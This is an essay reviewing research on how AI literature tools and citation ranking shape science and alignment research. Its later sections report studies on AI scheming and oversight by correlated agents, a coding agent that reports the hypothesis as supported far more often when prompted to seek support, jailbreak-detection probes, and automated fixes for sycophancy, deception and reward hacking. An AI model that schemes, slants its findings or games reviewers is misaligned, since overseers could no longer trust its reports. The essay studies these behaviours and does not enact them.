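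The study offers only a hint about ranking, but it suggests that popularity doesn't explain where scientists use AI. Hao and colleagues examined why scientists used AI on some topics and not others. The amount of available data made a difference, while the original impact of the work on a topic and the topic's funding priority made almost none. The University of Chicago's account of the study accordingly recommends gathering new data and creating incentives for research in areas with little data, which a change to search engines wouldn't provide.

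A few papers dominated the citations to AI research, which were more concentrated (Gini coefficient of 0.754) than citations to other papers (0.690). Cumulative advantage could produce this gap, but so could real differences in usefulness.

The explanation based on data gives another reason to expect AI tools to favour experiments on language models over agent foundations, even if every paper had an equal chance of being read. This reasoning is by analogy, though, because Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics, the two fields closest to alignment.

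Even for AI methods, the evidence doesn't all point to narrowing. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) cites a 2025 study by a different Liu and colleagues, which found that papers using AI tended to be more novel, in data ending in 2019. AI could still have narrowed science overall, since each paper might combine ideas in a new way while the papers together crowd into the same few areas. The same article distinguishes AI used as a research method from language models used for searching, framing and writing, and suggests that the language models may make familiar ideas easier to repeat.

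### Researchers who use language models

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring the effect of an AI research assistant. They studied what people read as well as what they cited.

The reading test used the launch of Bing Chat in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine. Kusumegi and colleagues had records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv, including which site sent the reader. They compared the change among readers from Bing with the change among readers from Google, which removes trends that affected both groups. After the launch, readers from Bing opened books at a 26.3% higher rate. The median age of the documents they opened fell by 0.18 years, and those documents had fewer citations.

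To study citations, the team looked for traces of AI-written text in the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints and compared authors' reference lists before and after the first trace, using authors with no traces as a control group. Authors who adopted AI became 11.9% more likely to cite books, although the effect wasn't statistically significant in the social science archive. Their references were 0.379 years (about four and a half months) newer and had 2.34% lower citation impact.

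Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that language models lead scholars to "a more diverse knowledge base". The three measures support this only in part, because none of them counts the topics or schools of thought an author cites. An author who replaced ten old papers on post-training with ten new ones would look more adventurous by these measures. The 2.34% difference is also small, and may partly reflect that newer references have had less time to be cited. The safer conclusion is that early use of language models did not push authors towards famous papers.

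That finding seems to conflict with GPT-4o's strong tendency to suggest highly cited references from memory. The two findings are compatible if most authors chose their own references. The detector picks up AI-written prose, so it also counts someone who found every paper on Google Scholar and used ChatGPT only to improve their English.

The Bing test is more relevant to search, but it also has gaps. Bing Chat may have attracted new users with different interests, and many people who arrived from Bing may never have opened the chatbot. The test also compares Bing with Google without isolating how either treats citations, so a chatbot that ranked by popularity could still have outperformed Google for other reasons.

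Mathijs de Vaan, a member of the team, said in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that they evaluated only citations they could confirm were real. The data also end in June 2024, before AI tools that carry out long literature searches on their own were available. Those tools select much more of what scientists read than Bing Chat did, so their effect could be larger or in the opposite direction.

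More recent data suggest that any widening may be fading. Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, analysed about two million mostly biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024. They estimated how much of each paper's text resembled the output of a language model, and compared the same author's work in the same field across years. Their measure of breadth was the entropy of the reference list:

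H = −Σ p_f log(p_f)

Here p_f is the share of references in field f, out of 26 fields. H is 0 if every reference comes from one field and highest when the references are spread evenly across all 26. Papers with more AI-like text cited a broader range of fields in every year, but the estimated effect on H fell from 1.28 in 2021 to 0.46 in 2024.

The drop is hard to interpret because ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021. The measure must have mainly picked up a style of writing that year, and perhaps some earlier software. By 2024 it picked up both style and real AI use. The weaker link could mean that AI users search more narrowly than before, or that a different group of people now writes in that style.

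Yan and Ni also found that papers with more AI-like text had become more "disruptive", meaning that later papers more often cited them without citing their references. This may be a sign of original work, or researchers citing these papers may have stopped tracing ideas back to their sources.

A division into 26 fields is probably too coarse to separate post-training from much of agent foundations, so a researcher could switch from one to the other without changing H.

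### Whole fields over time

If language models had narrowed a field, its papers should have become more alike after 2022. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year, it compared pairs of papers by how often each used various words and scientific terms. Its measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 if two papers use the same terms equally often and 1 if they have no terms in common.

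The average distance stayed almost flat in physics and mathematics but fell in the health and life sciences. The fall became much steeper after 2022, as one would expect if language models were responsible, but most of it came from standard passages about licensing, data and authors' contributions, which journals increasingly require. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 of the stock terms in these passages, the trend came much closer to flat.

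Computer science did become less varied. The decline was nearly linear, began well before ChatGPT, and seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to researchers concentrating on deep learning and generative AI. Much alignment research is part of computer science, so it developed in a field that was already narrowing for reasons unrelated to AI research assistants.

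This is good evidence against a sudden effect of language models, but weaker evidence about ranking, because computer scientists were already using search engines that count citations when the data begin. A steady effect of ranking would appear as a slow decline with no break in 2022, but so would convergence on methods that work.

An average over random pairs can also hide the loss of a small school of thought. Suppose 1% of a field's papers take an unusual approach and their distance from other papers is 1.00, while all other pairs average 0.95. If the unusual papers disappeared, the field's average would fall by only about 0.001. Agent foundations could disappear from computer science without visibly changing this kind of graph.

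### Ideas from research agents

Studies of published papers can't yet show much about agents that choose their own research questions. For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas with five agent designs and five language models, across 12 fields. Each run started from five seed papers on a related topic, and four of the five designs could also search for more papers. The prompts called for novel ideas, and one included the instruction to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

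| Measure | Agents' ideas | Human papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth (average distance between ideas in the same area) | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the seed papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The agents' ideas were more alike than human papers in 11 of the 12 fields, with mathematics as the exception. They were also closer to the seed papers in every field. Only 10.5% of the ideas included a research question that was absent from the seed papers, while 90.4% included a new method.

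Some of the gap probably comes from the study design. An agent had to build on five related papers at once, which pulls its ideas towards the middle of the group. The human papers in the distance comparison only had to cite one of the five, perhaps in passing, so they would lie further away. Short proposals written to a template may also resemble each other more than finished papers do.

Tang and Yang also estimate that the agents' ideas would have less impact. They scored each idea by the citations of the 20 human papers most similar to it. Among human papers, this score has a correlation of only 0.155 with a paper's own citations, so it is a poor guide to any single idea's impact. It also makes popularity the test of whether agents explore well. If anything, lower scores on this measure and on the keyword measure suggest that the agents weren't drawn to the most fashionable topics.

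Four of the five models were small and open, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, GPT-5.4, was stronger but produced the narrowest set of ideas, with a breadth of 0.518. Greater capability alone therefore didn't widen the range of ideas, although the test didn't include the most capable models now available.

Literature search seems to have helped agents move further from their starting papers. The design without search stayed closest, at 0.265, while the four with search reached between 0.313 and 0.382. The designs differed in other ways too, and Tang and Yang didn't vary how the search ranked its results. Their experiment shows that agents can stay close to their starting papers, so the choice of those papers matters, but it doesn't show what happens when citations determine that choice.

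Agents' analyses can vary quite a lot when someone else sets the question. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents each analyse the same data 20 times to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Human research teams had analysed those data in an earlier project and disagreed widely about the answer.

OpenAI's Codex agent chose methods about as varied as those of the human teams. Anthropic's Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for the human teams. No agent's model exactly matched a human team's, but the estimates were broadly similar.

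When the prompt told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that reported support rose from 10% to 90%, but the estimates hardly changed. Varied methods therefore don't guarantee independent conclusions if every agent gets the same slanted instructions.

The agents in this study worked on one social science question and received the data and hypothesis in advance, so the result has no direct bearing on ranking. But it is consistent with Tang and Yang's finding that agents vary methods more readily than questions. If the same is true in alignment, agents might test a popular safety technique in many ways without asking whether it addresses the right problem.

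### Changing only the reading list

Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of paper selection in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*. They gave language models the same instructions each time and changed only which eight papers the models read. The study covers 45,000 ideas on 15 machine learning topics, one of which combines alignment with fairness, safety and privacy.

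The researchers compared five ways of selecting papers, plus a condition with no papers. One method took the 100 most cited papers among those relevant to the topic and drew eight at random. Another did the same with the 100 papers closest in meaning to the topic. The other three followed references or shared concepts. Each method produced ten sets of papers per topic, and each model wrote five ideas from each set.

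Ideas from the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas written without literature. When Wang and colleagues pooled the ideas from all ten sets, however, the ideas from four of the five methods were 10.2% to 18.1% more varied than those written without literature. One of the four, selecting the most-cited papers, also had the highest average scores from AI judges for quality and for novelty relative to the papers supplied, though the differences were small.

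So selecting by citations didn't narrow the ideas as long as different runs got different papers. Two random draws of eight from the same 100 papers share only 0.64 papers on average. An AI research assistant usually doesn't choose papers at random. If it always returns the eight highest-ranked papers, everyone who asks the same question gets the same set, and the result for identical papers applies. The same would be true if it ranked papers purely by relevance.

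The test also favored citation ranking because all the papers dated from January to July 2026, so none had had time to build up a large citation lead. Ranking by citations was therefore closer to ranking by how quickly papers were gaining them, and the test never compared a ten-year-old classic with an obscure rival. The main comparison used four mid-sized open models from 2025. With their 2026 successors, reading papers no longer made the models' ideas more varied on average, mainly because the newer models produced more varied ideas without reading any.

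Wang and colleagues estimated each paper's influence by removing it and measuring how much the model's predictions for the text of its own idea changed. In 79.3% of ideas, only one or two of the eight papers had the most influence on the idea's four parts (motivation, core idea, approach and validation). The order of the papers also mattered. Even after the team shuffled them, whichever came first had 21.7% to 34.5% of the total influence, compared with an equal share of 12.5%.

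The "most-cited" method listed its papers by citation count, so this advantage went to the most popular paper in each set. An agent may therefore read a neglected paper in eighth place and still build mainly on the famous one at the top. Developers could reduce this bias by shuffling the papers before the model reads them.

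## What a citation ranker sees of alignment research

Reordering a reading list helps only the papers that are on it. Much alignment research appears on forums and blogs, where it gets votes and comments but few citations that an index would record. A citation ranker therefore covers experimental work better than conceptual work. It can also keep recommending an approach after some of its leading researchers have stopped working on it.

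### Papers and posts

For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected what the field had written up to early 2022. They found 707 papers on arXiv and 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site for researchers, so papers made up only about a quarter of the combined total. They also gathered 1,326 articles from blogs and personal websites, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, and 582 wiki entries.

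The arXiv figure was probably too low. The number of papers in the collection fell sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept increasing, so the team suspected that their hand-built list had missed recent work. They trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from other papers alignment researchers cite, and ran it on arXiv's AI section. With the papers it found included, alignment output had grown about as fast on arXiv as on the forum. The ratio of three posts to one paper is therefore a rough historical figure.

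Kirchner and colleagues then turned each title and abstract into an embedding and had an algorithm sort the articles into five clusters.

| Cluster | Articles | Where most of it appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment foundations (formal and conceptual groundwork) | 988 | Forum |
| Value alignment (learning what people want) | 670 | Forum |
| Tool alignment (systems such as language models) | 593 | arXiv |
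| Agent alignment (systems that act in an environment) | 567 | arXiv |
| AI governance | 383 | Forum |

The team chose the number of clusters partly by judgement, and articles in the same cluster may use quite different methods. But the split between theory on the forum and applied work on arXiv matters a lot for ranking. Suppose half of the agent alignment articles and a tenth of the foundations articles are on arXiv. A tool that indexes only arXiv would include about 284 agent alignment articles and 99 foundations articles, so foundations, the field's largest cluster, would look about a third the size of agent alignment.

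Adding forum posts to the index doesn't solve the problem if the ranker treats a missing citation count as zero. The first section's formula, which weights relevance at 0.7 and citations at 0.3, gave the well-cited Paper A a score of 0.79. A forum post with perfect relevance and no recorded citations scores 0.70, so no such post could outrank that paper. A developer could instead treat the count as unknown and fill in a typical value. With a citation term of 0.5, the same post would score 0.85.

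### What the catalogues miss

Newer surveys have tried to include forums, with mixed success. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* searched every Alignment Forum post from the year as well as arXiv papers, and collected about 800 links, but it still mostly captures work that already fits into a paper. Searching the forums is evidently not enough to find early-stage ideas, because they may not look like part of any research agenda.

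The catalogue's account of its methods, *Methodology*, adds that a language model's first pass over the links had systematic omissions, so people went through them again by hand. It also shows why the catalogue's growth can't be taken as the field's growth. The catalogue had about 300 links in 2024, and the team estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which alone would have brought the total to about 360. Most of the rise to 800 must therefore come from a wider search.

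In 2026, a newcomer to the field who writes as Corm used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to build a database meant for AI agents as well as people. An agent with a specific problem would go through short summaries and decide which papers to read in full. Corm describes the method in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*:

1. Claude searched for safety papers and for existing lists of them, which produced about 350 papers.
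2. Corm collected every paper that cited at least three of those, about 8,000 in all.
3. Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it was confident were about AI safety, then summarised and tagged them.

The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers. This method includes obscure work more readily than a citation ranker does, because a paper can get in without having been cited. But at least three of the paper's own references must be on the starting list, and an agent foundations paper that mostly cites forum posts could easily have fewer. Corm accepts that the database favours work close to the starting papers and underrepresents blog posts.

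Readers objected that many good forum posts were missing, and Corm began working on a way to add them. One reader asked about papers from Transformer Circuits, a website where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish. Most of these papers were already in the database through their arXiv versions. The reader hadn't known those versions existed, because they had almost no citations. Presumably people cite the web pages instead. If so, a ranker that relied on the arXiv record would treat some well-known papers as neglected.

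Corm thinks that most of the 4,000 papers do little to make AI safer, and that many good datasets are hidden in little-known papers. If both are true, readers need a filter, but fame isn't a very good one.

An older database shows how much a ranking can depend on what the collection includes. In 2020, Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which covered research on the safety of "transformative" AI. From the organisations they tracked, they counted 73 technical papers in 2019 and 50 in 2020. With web content included, the total rose from 125 in 2019 to 161 in 2020. Their selection of posts was haphazard, so the rise may not be real either, but a momentum ranker using only papers would have shown the field shrinking.

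They also noticed that papers on the edge of the subject, such as work on self-driving cars, can dominate citation counts because they have wider audiences. A citation shows that safety researchers valued a paper only if it comes from a safety paper. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, pointed out in the comments that the database included one robustness paper with DeepMind co-authors but omitted another by the same first author from the same year, which had four times as many citations and no DeepMind co-authors. Riedel replied that both the criteria and the time available were limited, and provisionally added the missing paper.

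*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used a map that groups papers by their citation links to look for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. That was a reasonable way to study those three areas, but it couldn't show how much conceptual work existed elsewhere.

### The rise of sparse autoencoders

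Sparse autoencoders are a good test of momentum because interest in them rose quickly and a leading team then publicly scaled back its work on them. They are a tool for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, called activations, and a single number may play a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and is trained to rebuild each state from only a few of them. Researchers hope each direction will correspond to one understandable concept.

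A common training objective is to minimise the average value of:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z)

Here h is the model's internal state, ĥ is the reconstruction, and z records how strongly each dictionary entry is used. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using too many entries, with λ setting the strength of the second penalty. The formula doesn't guarantee that the entries match concepts the model really uses, and whether they do later became a central dispute.

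Work on sparse autoencoders attracted attention on a forum before it appeared in a paper. An interim report from 13 December 2022 received 155 points (readers' net votes) on LessWrong, according to the site's list of posts on the subject, *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*. The paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, came nine months later, in September 2023, and was the third-ranked paper of the day on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and papers. In October 2023, a post linking to Anthropic's work on the same technique received 289 points. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues published the conference version of the September paper in 2024.

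*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, written by a researcher who avoided the excitement about sparse autoencoders, dates its peak to 2024. At that point, sparse autoencoders had not yet faced many hard comparisons with simpler methods.

### Why a leading team scaled back

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that they were giving less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. They had tested whether the technique helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot.

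The team compared their method with the obvious alternative, a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. Such a probe can learn accidental patterns in its training data. The team hoped that a probe using only a few dictionary entries would rely on the relevant concepts and so work better on unfamiliar requests. They trained both kinds of probe on one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and tested them on jailbreaks left out of that set.

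The linear probes performed almost perfectly even on the unfamiliar requests, while the sparse autoencoder probes did worse. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The autoencoders did help the team find accidental differences between their datasets, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Fixing those differences may have removed one of the linear probes' weaknesses, making the comparison slightly less favorable to the autoencoders.

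This experiment alone wouldn't have changed the team's direction, but other groups had also got poor results, and there were few convincing cases of sparse autoencoders beating simpler methods. Smith and colleagues speculated that interpretability researchers were "somewhat over invested" in sparse autoencoders. They still expected the technique to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and thought work on its basic flaws was worthwhile.

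Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the test showed. Marks argued that even an autoencoder that separated a model's concepts perfectly might not produce a better probe, so the result could reflect a limit of interpretability in general or a badly chosen task. But Marks agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts had good reason to be disappointed.

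*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the DeepMind study, added more evidence. Probes based on sparse autoencoders didn't consistently beat ordinary probes under difficult conditions, and simple methods matched them at finding accidental patterns in data.

### What momentum would have recommended

A ranker that followed citations would have given different advice from one that followed votes and other attention, especially at the beginning.

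| Date | Evidence available | Citation momentum | Attention momentum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | Interim forum report | No paper to rank | Favours sparse autoencoders |
| Late 2023 | First papers, with high votes | Too early to say much | Strongly favours them |
| 2024 | Conference paper and peak excitement | Favours them | Strongly favours them |
| 2025 | DeepMind's negative results | Probably favours them more than before | Also draws attention to the criticism |
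| 2026 | Many more papers, including critical ones | Probably still favours them | Uncertain |

The entries for citation momentum are inferences from the number of papers published, not from yearly citation counts. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*: one from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026 up to 12 October. They warn that these figures don't measure the field's growth, because they chose the studies for a survey and counted a 2024 preprint under 2025 if it was formally published that year.

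The figures can still show how momentum would behave. Suppose every study cited one founding paper from 2023. That paper would have gained 18 citations in 2024 and 53 in 2025, and would be on course for about 85 in 2026. Its momentum would be highest in the year after DeepMind's team scaled back. A ranker that tracked the growth rate would have detected a slowdown, from a near tripling to an increase of about 60%, but only in 2026.

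The delay arises partly because papers take time to finish and publish, and partly because critics cite the work they criticise, so many negative results can raise a founding paper's score. A citation ranker would also have had trouble showing readers the DeepMind results, because the team published them as a forum post and didn't think they would make a good paper. Readers who relied on the ranker would have had to learn of the problems from papers such as Kantamneni and colleagues'.

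An assistant that favoured topics with many papers would also have sent newcomers to sparse coding, the category that includes sparse autoencoders. The shallow review's section *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 44 papers on sparse coding from the year to November 2025 and three on "pragmatic interpretability", which applies simple tools such as probes directly to safety problems. Some of the DeepMind researchers were promoting that approach by then. A new category will naturally be small, though, and the 44 papers presumably include some that are critical of sparse coding.

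It is less clear that this advice would have been bad. Following momentum in 2023 would have led a researcher early to sparse autoencoders, a technique that deserved testing, and the negative results came from people who had put a lot of work into it. Lamsiyah and colleagues find that its usefulness depends on the task and on which simpler method it is compared with. A newcomer in 2025 could reasonably have worked on sparse autoencoders after reading the criticism, but recommending the founding papers without that criticism would have been a failure.

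### Was anything recognised late?

Alignment ideas with good evidence of late recognition are harder to find. One candidate is a simple method of finding a concept inside a model by subtracting the average activations for one class of examples from the average for another. In the discussion with Marks, another researcher recalled reporting in 2023 that this worked very well for both classifying examples and changing a model's behaviour. The results appeared in a paper only as a single figure in a larger study, and the researcher thought in hindsight that they should have received more attention.

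Later evidence supports the method. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test in which researchers tried to control which language a model answered in. The difference of averages scored 84.5 when applied directly to the activations and 42.3 when applied to sparse autoencoder features. The two versions used different layers of the model, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap.

This is still weak evidence of neglect. It depends on the recollection of someone whose own work was overlooked, and there are no yearly citation counts to calculate a beauty coefficient from. The case does show a blind spot, though, because any citations went to the larger study and a ranker had no separate record of the result in that figure.

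Another candidate is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), which trained systems using people's judgements of how the systems behaved. The method could teach complex new behaviours with only about an hour of a person's time. Versions of it later became a standard way to train chatbots. Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranks the paper 15th among the most influential from its 2017 conference, based on citations in papers and patents.

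One reader at first skipped *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* because relying on human feedback seemed like a step backwards, but later decided it was "a big deal", according to their 2021 reading notes of the same title. One person's change of mind doesn't make the paper a sleeping beauty, however. It appeared at a leading conference, with authors from OpenAI and DeepMind, and its high rank in 2026 doesn't show how quickly it gained citations.

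### Votes as another measure of popularity

Forum votes could fill part of the gap, because they cover theoretical posts with no citation record. They also arrive much faster than citations. Readers could vote for the sparse autoencoder report in December 2022, nine months before there was a paper to cite.

Negative results can also attract votes. *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, a list of the DeepMind team's posts, shows 117 points for the post on negative results, and 73 and 80 for two posts about the team's earlier progress. Three posts are too few to establish a pattern, and LessWrong's moderators had also curated the post on negative results, partly because the team had explained how the results changed its priorities. Curation probably brought the post more readers.

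But votes are a poor measure of scientific merit. On the same list, a job advertisement has 48 points. Readers can vote without checking an argument, and many will never do research on the subject. Scores also depend on how many people were using the site at the time, so a fairer ranker would compare posts from the same month. Position effects like those in the song experiments probably affect votes too.

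### A second look after a year

LessWrong tries to correct for early enthusiasm with an annual review. According to a comment under *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, a forum post announcing the 2023 paper, the review selects the posts that have best stood the test of time, and the site features the top fifty or so. The commenter hopes this measures lasting value better than votes do, and suggests that predicting the review's outcome could improve incentives sooner.

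Posts from 2023 became eligible for the review at the end of 2024, about one year after publication for a December post and almost two for a January post. Unlike a longer citation window, the review relies on people reconsidering posts directly, so a useful idea can do well even if nobody has cited it.

The timing would not have helped much with sparse autoencoders. The interim report became eligible for review at the end of 2023, soon after the October post received 289 points. Posts from 2023 became eligible at the end of 2024, shortly before the DeepMind team published its negative results. Reviewers could have anticipated the problems, but much of the evidence against the technique came later. A second review after three or four years would be more likely to catch such reversals.

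The review also depends on the judgement of people who use the site. If they share a mistaken assumption, waiting a year won't necessarily correct it. Fifty places is also few when Kirchner and colleagues' dataset contained more than 28,000 LessWrong posts in total. An AI research assistant would do best to use the result as an extra reason to include a post, because missing the top fifty is weak evidence that a post lacks value.

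### Do important ideas reach the papers anyway?

A defender of citation ranking can reply that the coverage gap matters less than it seems because good forum ideas eventually become papers. Sparse autoencoders went from an interim report to a conference paper in little more than a year. The study by Kantamneni and colleagues also began as a forum post, and the team explains in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that its results became "substantially more negative" between the post and the paper. In that case, a reader who waited for the paper got a more reliable answer.

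Turning a forum post into a paper can improve it, because authors have to describe their methods, add comparisons and respond to reviewers. A ranker that ignores forums therefore avoids some half-finished work, and waiting nine months for the paper may be acceptable to someone who isn't working at the frontier.

These examples are all experimental, however. A researcher can turn a promising experiment into a paper by adding more models and better baselines. It is much less obvious how to make a paper out of an argument about what corrigibility means, and Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tended to stay on the forum. Wentworth's account of the field suggests that the hardest problems are the least likely to produce results that fit into a paper.

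Examples of ideas that moved from posts to papers don't show how many ideas never did. A better test would be to count how many of the posts chosen in several years' annual reviews led to a paper within three years, with separate counts for experimental and theoretical work. If most of the theoretical posts didn't, adding them to the index would matter more than adjusting the weight on citations.

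## What changes when AI agents do the alignment research

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and assesses alignment experiments with little human direction. Such agents can read a literature and add to it within hours, so a bias in what they read could spread much faster than it does among people. On problems a benchmark can score, agents already find better training methods than experienced researchers propose, though most of the agents' methods are of the same type. Agents do much worse on open-ended questions, where they tend to drop good ideas too early.

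### The publication loop

The main worry is a feedback loop. An agent reads a ranked literature, proposes work based on it and publishes the result, which the next agent reads. If the ranking counts citations, the papers the first agent cited move up in it.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) demonstrates parts of this loop on a small scale, within one project at Anthropic. Four "librarian" agents searched the web and wrote a shared survey of existing methods. Five research agents then read the survey, proposed methods, wrote a short paper on each and posted their results to a forum with a leaderboard. They could also add entries to the survey, so earlier work could change the survey that later proposals started from. A team of five tested about 150 methods in up to 48 hours, so each agent completed the loop roughly every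 hour and a half.

The survey and the forum may both have affected the results. In tests on sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong), agents without internet access achieved 29.4% of the possible improvement with the survey and 20.7% without it. The full system achieved 23.3% with the forum and 17.1% without it. But Chen and colleagues ran each version only once for these comparisons, and repeated runs of the same version differed by more than these gaps.

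Agents can also get papers past reviewers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. One of three workshop papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold, though its developers withdrew it as agreed beforehand. A leading language-processing conference accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, which had some human help with the manuscript. A developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances, so these cases don't show how often agents succeed.

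The last step, in which citation ranking amplifies what agents publish, is still an assumption. Chen and colleagues' leaderboard ranked methods by benchmark score, not citations. Alemohammad and colleagues fed models' papers back to the models, but showed them in random order. Nobody seems to have run the whole loop with a citation ranker.

If the loop does work this way, the volume of agents' output could matter a lot. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote 1,601 short papers, and each had to cite at least five works, which makes at least 8,000 references. If all 150 or so papers on sycophancy had cited the same earlier study, it would have gained about 150 citations in two days. None of these papers entered a citation index, but as in the earlier example of fake citations, a hundred citations can be enough to lift a neglected paper above a well-known one. If a ranker gave agents' citations the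 same weight as human researchers' citations, a single project could change the order in which it ranks a small field's papers.

### Why agreement between agents counts for less

Nobody can safely deploy a very powerful AI system to find out whether it does harm. Alignment researchers therefore rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models and signals from inside a network. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that people often misjudge how much these proxies reveal about the property they care about.

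In one scenario, each generation of AI agents helps assess whether the next one is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Even if the agents doing the research aren't sabotaging it, the assessment could be badly wrong. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also share weights, training data and training methods, which may make their mistakes more alike than those of human researchers.

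In one example, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the successor has a 20% chance of being a schemer, and a test gives a reassuring result 80% of the time for an honest model and 40% of the time for a schemer. If ten independent tests all give reassuring results, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000. Because the ten papers share a theory, their results may not be independent, and the chance of scheming could be much higher.

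Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every test reassures 80% of the time whether or not the model is scheming. The probability that a schemer passes all ten tests is then:

0.9 × 0.4^10 + 0.1 × 0.8^10 ≈ 0.011

An honest model passes all ten with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.107. The results are therefore only about ten times as likely from an honest model as from a schemer, and the chance of scheming is still about 1 in 40. A hundred more tests based on the same theory would hardly change that chance.

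Citations from agents have a similar problem. Different models' preferences among real papers are so strongly correlated that citations from even ten thousand agents would be worth fewer than two independent judgements. Copies of one model would presumably agree even more.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent selected a few key papers to make the evidence more manageable, people would have to trust its judgement about which papers matter, which is also the difficulty with an AI-ranked reading list. They instead suggest having an agent condense a large literature into a few new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies alone, and the accuracy of its predictions would show how much the new studies had preserved. This could save reviewers a lot of reading, but if the original literature was narrow, accurate new studies would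 be just as narrow.

Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how correlated agents' mistakes are. Human researchers share assumptions too. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a shared mistake, because a company could deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds it.

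### Problems that a benchmark can score

Chen and colleagues studied problems that depend less on this kind of judgement. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten known failures of language models:

- sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty;
- jailbreaks and prompt injection (following instructions hidden in the material a model is processing);
- power seeking, reward hacking, social bias and privacy violations.

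The models they tried to fix were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that achieved 60% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score 0, though its ordinary average would be 40%.

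For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with these methods also did better than the untrained models in almost all audits in which another AI system tried to provoke the failure in conversation.

Using several benchmarks seems to have been important. When agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on it, but only 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. An agent rewarded only for predicted citations could likewise improve on that measure without improving on others.

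The agents also beat human proposals. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. On the seven failures these ideas covered, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas and the best of 150 noisy results will partly reflect luck. The result is still strong, given that the agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

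For each failure, though, most of the agents' methods were of one type. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen and colleagues say that the dominant literature drove this convergence. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary which papers the agents read. The agents may have relied on what they remembered from training, and the limit of about 30 minutes' training per method discouraged slower approaches such as reinforcement learning. The agents could also change methods, switching to preference optimisation for jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty once it performed better.

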